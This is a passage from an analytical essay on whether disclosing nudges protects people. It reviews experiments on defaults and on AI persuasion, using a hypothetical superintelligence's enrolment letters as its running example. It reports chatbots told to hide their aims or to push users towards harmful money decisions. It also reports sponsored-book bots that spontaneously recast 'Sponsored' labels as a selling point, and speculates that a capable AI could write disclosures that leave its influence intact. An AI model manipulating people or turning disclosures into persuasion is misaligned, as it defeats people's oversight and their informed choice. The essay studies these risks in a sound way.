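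A reader might instead have her own AI system examine the letter. That system would probably need to be nearly as capable as the designer to find what the designer had done, and she would have to trust its answer. This may be very useful to her, but she would not have detected the nudge herself.

The blunter remedy is to forbid the tuning and require the designer to send everyone the same letter. The designer would still choose the letter, but a registry could publish it, and experts, journalists and neighbours could all examine the same text.

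### Refusing without noticing

Many people think detection matters because nobody can easily resist an influence they can't notice. De Marco and Douglas reconstruct this as an argument with three premises:

1. A nudge is permissible only if people can easily resist it.
2. People can easily resist a nudge only if they can easily become aware of it.
3. People can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.

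It follows that only transparent nudges are permissible. The third premise is nearly true by definition if "transparent" means that people can easily become aware of the nudge. De Marco and Douglas argue against the second premise.

In De Marco and Douglas's first counterexample, Jacob works for a company whose chief executive, Giovanni, wants to sell more of the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the cafeteria and secretly has them placed at eye level. Jacob has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for something healthier and takes that. He doesn't know that the placement could affect him or that anyone planned it. They say that he easily resisted the nudge.

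Jacob may not have resisted anything, because the snacks never tempted him. Liliana's example addresses this objection. She is on a diet and does feel tempted, but she reminds herself why she made her plan and moves on to the till. If resisting must also mean undoing the temptation, she can imagine that the chocolate pudding is mud. She doesn't need to know about Giovanni's scheme in either version.

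A critic could still insist that resisting a nudge means intending to defy it, which requires knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistibility would then lose its moral importance. For example, a very weak nudge might promote salad to a customer who effortlessly takes the pudding she wanted all along. The critic's definition would imply a strong reason against this nudge merely because she couldn't easily have found out about it, which is hard to believe.

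This argument seems right, and it helps the enrolment scheme. De Marco and Douglas hold that someone who intentionally acts against a nudge's purpose has resisted it. A man who doesn't want anyone altering his brain can do this by writing "No, thank you", without knowing what a default is or that a superintelligence worked on the tone of his letter.

But Jacob and Liliana both knew what they wanted before they saw the snacks, and Liliana could feel the temptation she was fighting. Many of the four in ten adults whose treatment depends on the default may have no settled view, and a well-chosen letter needn't feel like a temptation. They could write the sentence as easily as anyone else, but the nudge affects whether they ever want to write it or get round to it, so making refusal easy mainly protects people who already disagree.

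Transparency can even make refusal harder. In De Marco and Douglas's example, an employer tells its staff that it enrols them in a pension by default to increase their savings. Employees may take this as a credible recommendation from someone who knows better, and become less willing to opt out. A notice revealing that a superintelligence picked the treatment could discourage refusal much more strongly.

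De Marco and Douglas consider single nudges aimed at individual people, and set aside the extra problems of policies for whole populations. They also accept that there may be other reasons for transparency. Bovens's concern about government is one. Even if citizens could refuse every nudge without effort, they might still be unable to see what the government was trying to do to them.

### Fitting the disclosure to the reader

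No single notice will be clear to everyone, so a designer might adapt the notice to each reader. Calboli calls this personalized transparency. Digital services make it feasible because they can show each user a different screen and record what the user does next.

Calboli considers two ways to personalize notices about nudges. In the first, the service keeps the notice for people who decide by intuition but drops it for people who tend to deliberate anyway, so that they can spend their attention on other aspects of the choice. In the second, everyone gets a notice, in words or pictures depending on which they understand better. He endorses the second, but rejects the first if dropping the notice makes people less likely to deliberate or to scrutinize the policy. He holds that personalization must not impair either activity for any individual.

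It's difficult to check whether a designer is following this rule because, as Calboli says, we can't tell from behaviour whether somebody deliberated. A customer who takes the fries may have acted on impulse or decided after careful thought that they were worth it. He suggests neuroscience might help tell the difference. In the enrolment example, the superintelligence would presumably be the one interpreting the brain scans.

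The larger worry is that a tailored disclosure gives the designer another chance to influence the reader. Michaelsen says that adding a disclosure turns an intervention into a "double nudge", because people also react to the disclosure's tone, timing and placement. Calboli distinguishes a nudge that is effective at changing behaviour from a safeguard that is effective at promoting deliberation and scrutiny. But the same designer would choose both, using the same data about the same person. If two notices are equally clear to her but one makes her less likely to opt out, a designer that wants her enrolled has a reason to send that one.

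Calboli's second version could avoid much of this problem if readers tailored the notice themselves. The health service could let them choose from a short, fixed list of formats, such as plain text, pictures or a recording, made by people with no stake in the enrolment figures. A notice that the designer tailored perfectly to each reader might be clearer to some, but they would have no way of telling what else the designer had tailored it to do.

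## Experiments that tell people they are being nudged

Bovens, who separated type from token transparency, also wrote that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges such as the cafeteria layout "typically work better in the dark". If a school tells students that it rearranged the food to improve their diets, they may go back to the fries. If an employer explains that people overvalue what they already have, its staff may lose interest in Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which workers commit part of their future pay rises to their pensions.

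In 2011, a committee of the British House of Lords thought that telling people directly about a nudge would be ethically best, as Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues recount in *Warning* (2015). The committee settled for nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller openness might make nudges less effective.

The prediction also bears on whether disclosure makes a nudge acceptable. If it does, that is presumably because people who know about an influence can correct for it if they want to. In the enrolment example, four in ten adults get the treatment only because of the default. If learning this gave them back control, at least some of them should choose differently, unless they are all content to be steered. A notice that changes nobody's choice would suit the health service, but it would make the claim that the notice restored people's control harder to defend.

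### Four tests of the conjecture

Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating how doctors should treat someone who is near death and too ill to speak. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, about 50 years old on average. (The article gives their number as both 758 and 1,027. The smaller figure is probably right, since Loewenstein and colleagues' 2014 slides list 759.) For each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, participants could accept it to prolong life, decline it for comfort, or leave the decision to someone else. A random half got a form with "decline" already selected, and the rest got one with "accept" selected. Some learned about the defaults before they started and others only after they finished.

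Among people who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9% of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% did when the default was prolonging life, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Among people who knew, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of 9.5 points.

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can be open about defaults without losing much of their impact. That's a generous reading of a gap that shrank by two fifths. But each of the four groups had fewer than 200 people, so the shrinkage could easily be noise. The experiment suggests that the default still worked, but it can't show whether the warning weakened it. The warning may also have had an effect that nobody was looking for, since people who got it left fewer decisions to someone else (about 22% of answers, against 29%).

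In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar describe offering free hot chocolate to 210 people at an American university. The default, posted on a large sign, was either whipped cream or no whipped cream, and customers could ask for the other. Some customers also saw a second sign that disclosed the default and its purpose. Without the second sign, 100% took cream when it was the default and 6% when it wasn't. With the second sign, the figures were 90% and 2%, so the default had about the same effect whether or not it was disclosed.

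They got the same result online. On a site that pays people small sums for simple tasks, 429 workers could choose up to eleven surveys. They completed 9.6 on average when all eleven were preselected and 7.0 when only one was. Disclosure made no detectable difference in this experiment or in one where 363 students decided how much to share on an imaginary social network.

Steffel and colleagues think that knowing about a default doesn't enable people to correct for it, just as knowing that a picture is an optical illusion doesn't stop them from seeing the illusion. On their account, a default leads people to think first of reasons for keeping it, and the reasons that come first count for more. Getting people to say why they would prefer one option or the other reduced the default's effect, because it made them consider both.

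According to The Conversation's *Default choices have big impact*, participants thought it was fairer to use a default when its purpose was disclosed in advance, and they were more willing to deal again with the person who set it.

The best evidence for Bovens comes from Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?* They gave 1,098 online participants a 50-cent bonus and let them donate any part of it to UNICEF. Without a nudge, 46% gave something. When "yes" and the full 50 cents were preselected, 62% did. A third group saw the same preselection with a message explaining that defaults can affect behaviour and that companies often use them for this purpose, and 50% donated. The default therefore increased the share who donated by about 16 points without the message and about 4 points with it.

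This result would be striking if the evidence for it were stronger. Gråd and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025, which fits a one-sided test that only checks whether disclosure lowered donations. A two-sided test would give about 0.05. They also tried disclosing two other nudges, a statement that 80% of people donate and a question about what would be morally right. Disclosure had no significant effect for either one, or when they pooled all three nudges. With only one borderline result out of three, the effect could well be due to chance.

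*Transparent defaulting*, Yavor Paunov's 2020 doctoral thesis, describes an experiment in which explaining a default made people more likely to keep it. The 179 participants chose how long a study they would take part in. Only 11% picked eight to ten minutes when nothing was preselected. When that option was preselected, 27% kept it. When the researchers also explained why they had preselected it and how preselection works, 47% kept it. The groups had only about 60 people each, so the exact sizes of these effects are doubtful, but Bovens would have expected the last figure to be below 27%.

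Two related experiments suggest that it matters whether people learn about a nudge from the institution using it. Participants imagined that their university had preselected some of their courses. In the first experiment, 51% switched courses when they got no explanation, and 38% switched when the university told them what it was doing and why. Another group imagined that they had read about defaults in an article and worked out the university's purpose for themselves. They had the same information as the people the university told, but 53% of them switched. A second experiment with a German-speaking sample showed the same pattern. In that experiment, people who got no explanation from the university also felt slightly more deceived.

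So what people knew about the default made no difference by itself, but they complied more when the university was candid with them. In later work, Paunov separated the parts of the disclosure and found that stating the aim raised compliance. Explaining how defaults generally affect people didn't noticeably change what they chose, though that explanation ought to help someone who wants to correct for a default.

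### The 2025 meta-analysis

The experiments have produced conflicting results. Bruns and colleagues pooled studies that appeared up to 20 July 2024. They found 23 publications with 117 effects and 15,855 participants, including the work by Steffel, Gråd and Paunov but not the experiment on advance directives. Fifty-five of the effects concern what people chose. The other 62 concern intentions and opinions, such as whether people felt the nudge threatened their freedom, and disclosure made no detectable difference to these.

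For choices, the average effect was g = 0.12 in favour of transparent nudges. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results within the groups, with a small correction for studies with few participants. Researchers can use it to combine results measured in different units, such as donations in cents and numbers of surveys. A g of 0.12 is small. If half of people accept an undisclosed default, roughly 55% would accept a disclosed one.

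The average is also fragile, as the other estimates for choices show:

| Estimate | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 effects | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Effects from preregistered studies | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Corrected for small-study bias (PET) | −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| Corrected for small-study bias (PEESE) | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Selection model | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
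| The two effects counted as field studies | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 |

PET and PEESE correct for the fact that small studies are often published only if they find something impressive. Both methods use the way effects change as studies become more precise to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Here both estimates are slightly below zero.

The selection model estimates how the significance of a result affects its chance of publication. Such corrections usually shrink an effect, but this one more than triples it. Bruns and colleagues take this as a sign that significant results are missing from the literature. That could be right, because "disclosure does no harm" was the newsworthy finding in this field, and a null result supports it. They also cite a simulation study in which this kind of model did better when effects vary a lot, as they do here. But reasonable corrections produce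 estimates as far apart as −0.09 and 0.40, so we don't know the size or even the direction of the average effect.

A more basic problem is that most of these studies compare a disclosed nudge with an undisclosed one and have no group without a nudge. If the nudge never worked, disclosing it can't make it work less well, and transparency will appear harmless. Bruns and colleagues therefore looked separately at the studies that included a no-nudge group, and compared how far disclosed and undisclosed nudges each moved people from that group's behavior. They found no significant difference. They call the main result "robust" in their introduction, but concede at the end of the same paragraph that it did not hold in this analysis.

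Much of the positive average comes from studies classed as "other", where g was 0.23, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 in health, the environment and charitable giving. Several of the "other" studies used disclosures that asked participants to help the researchers. Asking for help is a good way to get people to comply, but it has little to do with transparency.

The range of nudges is also narrow, with defaults accounting for 103 of the 117 effects (88%). Only two effects count as field results, both from a Dutch study of takeaway food, although the hot chocolate stand arguably should count as a third.

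These results are fairly good evidence against the strong version of Bovens's conjecture, that a simple default would stop working once people heard about it. They are poor evidence that disclosure makes defaults stronger, and they don't rule out a moderate loss of effect. At the lower end of the PET interval, an acceptance rate of 50% would fall to about 38%, as large a drop as Gråd and colleagues observed.

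### How dark the dark was

In a 2024 review, Patrik Michaelsen reaches a similar verdict on effectiveness but questions whether the experiments compared people who understood a nudge with people who didn't. Several studies gave participants simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure, and Michaelsen reports that only around 50% of the answers, or fewer, were correct. Many people in the supposedly uninformed groups may also have noticed the nudge. In one group of students, 71% noticed a "hidden" default. If half of the informed group doesn't understand the nudge and most of the uninformed group has noticed it, we should expect the two groups to choose similarly even if knowing about a nudge does change people's choices.

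Michaelsen points out that the disclosure is also a second nudge. When Paunov and colleagues tested one of their disclosure messages without a default, it moved people at least as much as the default alone, and the two together moved them most. The higher compliance in such studies is therefore partly due to the persuasive effect of the message itself.

Some of these messages are hardly neutral. Michaelsen quotes one telling participants that by keeping the default "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many participants come from online panels where the researcher approves their work and sometimes their pay, so they have reasons to be agreeable. A citizen who gets a letter from a health service is in a different position, though she may also have reason to be agreeable if she will need the service later.

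The stakes are also tiny. People gave up a few cents or a few minutes, or made choices that had no consequences, so they may not have cared enough to resist. In one of the more serious tests, the default was to give away €8 of a €10 fee, and disclosure still had no significant effect. Real policies can provoke much stronger reactions. After the Dutch House of Representatives voted to make organ donation the default, the number of people registering as non-donors briefly jumped to about 40 times its usual level, and some of them had previously agreed to donate. This was a public fight over a contested law, not a test of disclosure, but it shows that people can react strongly to a default they know about and object to.

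The nudge's purpose probably matters as well. Michaelsen mentions an experiment by Steffel and colleagues about fitting out an apartment, in which disclosing the nudge made people less likely to choose luxury extras but no less likely to choose environmentally friendly ones. Michaelsen suspects that the effect of transparency depends largely on whether the nudge fits the chooser's own values and interests.

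### Three readings of an unchanged choice

Suppose that eight in ten adults stay enrolled in the enhancement scheme whether or not the health service sends them a notice. This may be because they endorse the nudge. They learn from the notice that the default is meant to get more people treated and are happy with that, much as someone might be happy for a friend to hide their cigarettes. In that case, it would be silly to complain that the notice changed nothing.

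It's also possible that they never took in the notice. The man who left his unopened is the extreme case, but Michaelsen's figures suggest that many people look at a disclosure without understanding it. This can hide a real effect. If a notice leads an extra 10% of those who understand it to decline, and only half understand it, enrolment falls by five points, which an experiment with 100 people in each group would usually fail to detect.

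Alternatively, people may have understood the notice and the default influenced them anyway, as Steffel and colleagues would predict. In that case, the notice gave them knowledge but no more control. This possibility is the troubling one for the scheme's legitimacy, and enrolment figures can't distinguish it from wholehearted endorsement.

Individuals can change their minds even when the overall percentage stays constant. Some may reject the nudged option because they resent being steered, while others accept it because they appreciate the honesty. In the donation experiment, the nudges raised giving only among participants who didn't see them as manipulative. But Gråd and colleagues asked about manipulation after participants had made their choice, so those who had kept the money may have been quicker to call the nudge manipulative.

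Better experiments could separate these explanations. To test for inattention, researchers could randomly assign some participants to answer questions about the notice correctly before choosing, and others to answer equally tedious questions about something else. If both groups make similar choices even though nearly everyone in the first group understands the notice, inattention can't be the explanation. Random assignment is necessary because people who read the notice carefully may differ from careless readers in other ways.

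To distinguish endorsement of a choice from the influence of a default, an experiment has to give different people opposite defaults. People with a considered view about a treatment should make the same choice whichever option they started from. In the advance directive study, people who knew about the defaults still favoured comfort 51% of the time under one form and 41% under the other. The forms were assigned at random, and the notice said that other participants had the opposite default, so people had little reason to take their own default as advice. About one answer in ten therefore seems to have depended on which form a person received. Those answers are hard to describe as considered views about feeding tubes, though some may reflect indifference or come from people who skimmed the notice.

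The same study shows that a default is hard to undo later. People who had learned about the defaults only after finishing the form then filled in a second one with nothing preselected. They favoured comfort 47% of the time if they had started with the comfort default and 36% if they hadn't. Loewenstein and colleagues can't say whether this was because the default had changed how people thought about dying, because people wanted to be consistent, or because they couldn't be bothered to think again.

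However, neither the default nor the warning made a visible difference to answers on the more general question of whether the overall goal should be comfort or a longer life. At least three quarters of people in every group chose comfort. Defaults had a large effect on the same question when seriously ill patients filled in real directives, so Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants already had firm views.

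For the enrolment scheme, the health service could enrol a random half of adults, leave the other half out, make sure everyone understands the arrangement, and a month later require each person to answer yes or no. If 60% say yes in both halves, the default had no lasting effect on people who understood it. If 80% of the enrolled half and 40% of the other half still say yes, the default did have a lasting effect. The health service should also ask people whether they mind being steered this way, because someone can want the treatment but object to the method, or have no firm opinion about the treatment and be glad that somebody else picked a default.

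### Ticked boxes and tuned letters

These experiments test nudges that are easy to understand. Two or three sentences can explain a preselected box, and a person who wants to counter it knows roughly how to imagine the box empty and choose again. Even so, disclosing the nudge mostly doesn't change what people choose. No equivalent instruction exists for a letter whose effect depends on a combination of hundreds of features, so a notice probably wouldn't give readers more control over the letter than over the box.

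That extrapolation could fail. People may be far more suspicious of a superintelligence than of a researcher who wants ten minutes of their time, and they may think much harder about a permanent change to their brains than about whipped cream. None of the experiments involved a designer who knew much more than the participants, or a decision as serious as permanently changing one's brain.

The finding that applies most directly to a far smarter choice architect is that a disclosure can itself persuade people. Paunov raised acceptance of a default from 27% to 47% with a short message that humans wrote, apparently because candour made them look sincere. A designer that can compare millions of honest notices could presumably find a more persuasive one. The enrolment figures would look the same whether the notice had won people over in this way or left them free to make up their own minds.

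## Experiments that tell people an AI is steering them

Telling people about an ordinary nudge usually changes its effect very little, but the designers of ordinary nudges know only a little more than the people they steer. AI chatbots are closer to the superintelligence in the enrolment example, because they already change people's minds more effectively than trained humans do. Several research teams have tested what happens when people learn that a chatbot is an AI, that it is trying to persuade them, or which methods of persuasion it is using.

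### How well AI systems persuade and predict

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The toughest human competitors were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who picked the policy issues, had three weeks to prepare and could win £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI model raised it by about 21 pence.

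The models' advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models almost instantly produced 294 words full of factual claims. A model held to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI's methods. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points initially to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

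Tailoring the message to the person has mattered surprisingly little so far. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 people about 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person added about 0.4 points on average. They also tried a crude version of what the superintelligence does with its letters. At each turn a model drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model, trained to predict belief change, picked the most promising one. This added 2.3 points for freely available models and about 0.6 points for the leading commercial ones.

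AI systems are less impressive at predicting individuals. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialist psychological models in all but one of the experiments where they could compare the two. Its average score is equivalent to giving the option a person chose a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialist models. That still leaves considerable uncertainty about what a person will choose, even though Centaur was given the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model that predicts people's choices in one task from what they did in others, which is closer to what a health service would need, but its gains are smaller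 on tasks it wasn't trained on.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar limits for a newer model called Chiron. Across 29 domains, most of them questionnaires, Chiron predicted people's answers with an average accuracy of 50%, compared with 39% to 42% for the leading general-purpose models.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the plans for economics studies whose results came out only after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, and half were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. For a yes-or-no outcome that splits people about evenly, that is less than three percentage points. The models' stated ranges of uncertainty were also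 roughly right.

So today's systems resemble Carolyn, the cafeteria manager who can foresee how a layout will affect her customers as a group. They could probably estimate fairly well how many adults would stay enrolled under a default, but they couldn't reliably identify the four in ten whose treatment depends on the default.

### Labels that name the source

The simplest disclosure tells people that an AI wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

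The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any effect was small. Participants had noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it, including most of those who saw the false one. The word "expert" may have cancelled out some distrust of AI, and the experiment dates from 2024, when people had less experience with AI.

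In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) got the same result in live conversations. They had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier participants had been relatively easy to persuade on them. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the bot's position, while those who saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it saying they were talking to an AI moved 13.1 points. EU law now requires this kind of notice.

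Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label told people nothing new, because 98% to 99% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because the label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues also made no difference, even though it told most readers something new. Only 31% of people who saw no label in that experiment thought an AI had written the message.

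Another explanation is that an argument's quality often has little to do with its source. The case for paying student athletes is no weaker because an AI wrote it. An AI-generated photograph of an event, however, is poor evidence that the event happened. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

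In the enrolment example, then, adding "an AI system wrote this letter" to the notice would probably do little to weaken the letter's influence.

### Sponsored books

A disclosure can also reveal that the chatbot is favouring something. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly designated one in five of the books it showed them as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote those books.

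Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 points wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the warning was useless. Based on the reported standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart, which slightly weakens the comparison.

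The labels may have drawn attention to the wrong books. The chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly, but their caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted people's choices. A "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't alert anyone to faint praise for the book next to it. Even among people who saw the labels, nearly two in three couldn't correctly identify afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted.

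Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, and only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. Next, the researchers explained the whole experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone decide again. Among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five points, so most who had wanted their book before the explanation still wanted it afterwards.

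Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody could swap their book for another. If a chatbot steers a reader away from a novel she would have loved and towards one she will merely like, she may still prefer the second novel to a dollar, even after she learns exactly what happened.

The full explanation also reduced keeping by five points among people who had already seen the warning and the labels. They already knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books, so they evidently learned something else from the explanation that mattered to them and wasn't in the labels.

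### Showing people the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group a much blunter notice. It added a sentence to the same AI label, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The notice also named the position the bot would argue for, quoted the main part of its instructions, and disclosed that the bot had been told not to admit what it was doing. People in this group moved 6.3 points. After statistical adjustment, they moved 6.8 points less than people who saw only the AI label, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 to 9.3.

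The bot behaved the same way towards everybody, because the server running it had no data on who had seen which card, so the difference came from how people listened. Those who saw the instructions reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't noticeably angrier. They also stayed in the chat slightly longer, so leaving early doesn't explain why the bot's effect on them was smaller. They wanted stiffer penalties for the campaign behind the bot.

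The card revealed the bot's goal, its method and its order to hide the goal together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The order to hide the goal could easily have accounted for much of the effect. It is fairly ordinary for a campaign to want to persuade people, but an order to conceal the attempt gives them a specific reason for distrust.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, went further and exposed the tactics during the conversation. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a secret, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, an interface called DISARM tagged each manipulative reply. Clicking on a tagged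 reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

DISARM reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards the chatbot's aim by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. Trust that the chatbot had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. But fewer than one in twenty of people's messages confronted the chatbot about its motives, and about 40% showed no resistance at all.

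DISARM relied on information that users would rarely have. The researchers made the chatbot choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the interface took its explanations from that plan. They had also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. A person who had only her enrolment letter would have the same trouble identifying the tactics in it.

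### What these disclosures changed

The content of a disclosure seems to matter more than its presence. The best evidence comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, because they compared two disclosures in a single experiment. Identifying the bot as an AI did not measurably change its effect, while revealing its purpose and instructions halved it. DISARM, which explained a chatbot's influence phrase by phrase, cut that influence by nearly four fifths, but the chatbot, topics and measure were different, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable.

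The bookshop experiment fits this pattern less well. Participants knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books, and most of them still chose a sponsored book. They may have had little reason to mind, because the book was free and the sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. By contrast, the policy bot was hiding its goal, and the advice bot was trying to get people to do something harmful. People may push back when a disclosure gives them grounds for distrust, rather than simply because they know they are being influenced. This would explain all of the results, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

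We also can't assume that a smaller shift means better judgement. Someone who hears a good argument for the first time ought to change her mind a little, even if the speaker hoped she would. The policy bot was instructed to use facts and evidence, so some of the 6.3 points that remained after people were warned about it may reflect ordinary learning, and so may some of the points that disappeared. Nobody in these experiments saw a warning about an honest adviser. If people discount good advice as heavily as bad advice after a warning, the warning has made them more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

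There are good reasons to doubt that people can protect themselves by judging the content. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims also persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

All of these studies except the bookshop and the donation experiment also relied on people to report their own opinions. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion may not want to admit that it did, so the halving could partly reflect a change in what people were willing to report.

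### Why the enrolment notice might work differently

The purpose given in the enrolment notice is benevolent, so if people push back mainly when they find grounds for distrust, its readers have little reason to push back. The notice might even make them more willing to stay, as in Paunov's experiments, where people complied more when an institution was candid about its aim.

If the notice halved the default's 40-point effect, as the card halved the policy bot's, six in ten adults would stay enrolled instead of eight in ten. In a country of 50 million adults, ten million people would still take a permanent treatment because of the default. If the notice worked as Paunov's did, more than eight in ten might stay. We can't predict which is more likely from the chatbot experiments, because none of them tested disclosure of a benevolent aim.

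Arguing back also requires people to pay attention. The policy bot worked through conversation, and its participants had to look at the card for at least ten seconds before continuing. People who keep a default out of inertia have no argument to resist. Disclosure might do more to counter the effect of the letter's wording, which influences only people who read it.

The designer in the enrolment example is also much more capable than any of these chatbots. Today's models persuade largely by producing many claims quickly. Anyone can understand that from a short card and respond in a fairly simple way, such as by slowing down or looking for the other side of the argument. The tuned letters are much harder to counter. A disclosure that halves a 13-point effect today might remove much less of the influence of a designer that could predict how each reader would respond to the disclosure.

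Most importantly, the researchers wrote the disclosures without any input from the chatbots. The policy bot had no information about the card. The bookshop came closest to an exception. When the chatbots had to promote books with a visible "Sponsored" label, they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant, though nobody had told them to. This is a fairly clumsy trick, but it shows how a persuader can turn a disclosure into part of the pitch. The superintelligence, which writes its own notice, could do this far better.

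Researchers could test this with existing chatbots by repeating Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but letting the bot write the card for half of the participants, provided it stated the same facts about the bot's goal, method and instructions as the researchers' card. If the researchers' card halved the bot's influence again but the bot's own card left it at 13 points, the bot's card would have given participants the same information without protecting them. Researchers could also vary whether the bot was arguing for something in the participant's interest.

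## How a fully disclosed design can still steer

A designer can steer people without lying or keeping secrets, and secrecy can even make the steering less effective. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when the promoted books carried a "Sponsored" label, compared with 40.7% when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions. The difference is presumably because a persuader that has to stay unnoticed has to hold back.

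Two calculations show how far a designer can openly steer people. The first assumes perfectly rational people who know exactly how the designer decides what to tell them. The second assumes ordinary readers and a designer that chooses from honest letters.

### A rule that everyone knows

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a sender can benefit from persuading a perfectly rational receiver who knows what the sender is doing. In their model, the sender chooses a rule for what the receiver will hear in each possible situation, commits to it, and shows it to her. She then gets a message, updates her beliefs correctly, and does whatever is best for her. The sender can't lie, because the message must follow the rule.

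Their example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the same numbers work for the enhancement. Suppose there is no default and everyone has to answer yes or no. The treatment suits 30% of adults, and the rest are better off without it. People can't tell which group they are in, but the designer has a test that shows this. A person accepts if the chance that the treatment suits her is at least one half, which makes sense if taking it by mistake is as bad as declining it by mistake. Without more information, everyone declines, because that chance is only 30%.

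Now suppose the designer wants as many acceptances as possible. If it gave everyone their test result, 30% would accept. Instead, it publishes a rule. It will recommend the treatment to everyone it suits, and also to three in seven of the people it doesn't suit, chosen by lot. It will tell the others that the treatment isn't for them. Out of 100 adults:

| | Suited | Unsuited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
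| Get a recommendation | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Learn that it doesn't suit them | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Someone who gets a recommendation knows that half of the people who get one are suited, so her own chance is exactly 50% and she accepts. Sixty people accept, and half of them shouldn't have. The designer deceived nobody. They all knew the rule, and they knew why the designer had picked it. (If the exact tie looks suspicious, the designer can recommend the treatment to slightly fewer unsuited people, which makes accepting strictly better.)

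The designer can make the recommendation to at most three in seven unsuited people. If it went to any more, those who received it would have a less than 50% chance of being suited, and nobody would follow it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rational updating puts only one limit on a sender: the beliefs people end up with must average out to the belief they started with. Here 60% of people end up at 50% and 40% end up at zero, which averages to the original 30%. Within that limit, the designer chooses the beliefs most useful to it, raising people's confidence just enough for them to accept and leaving only those who decline certain that they are unsuited.

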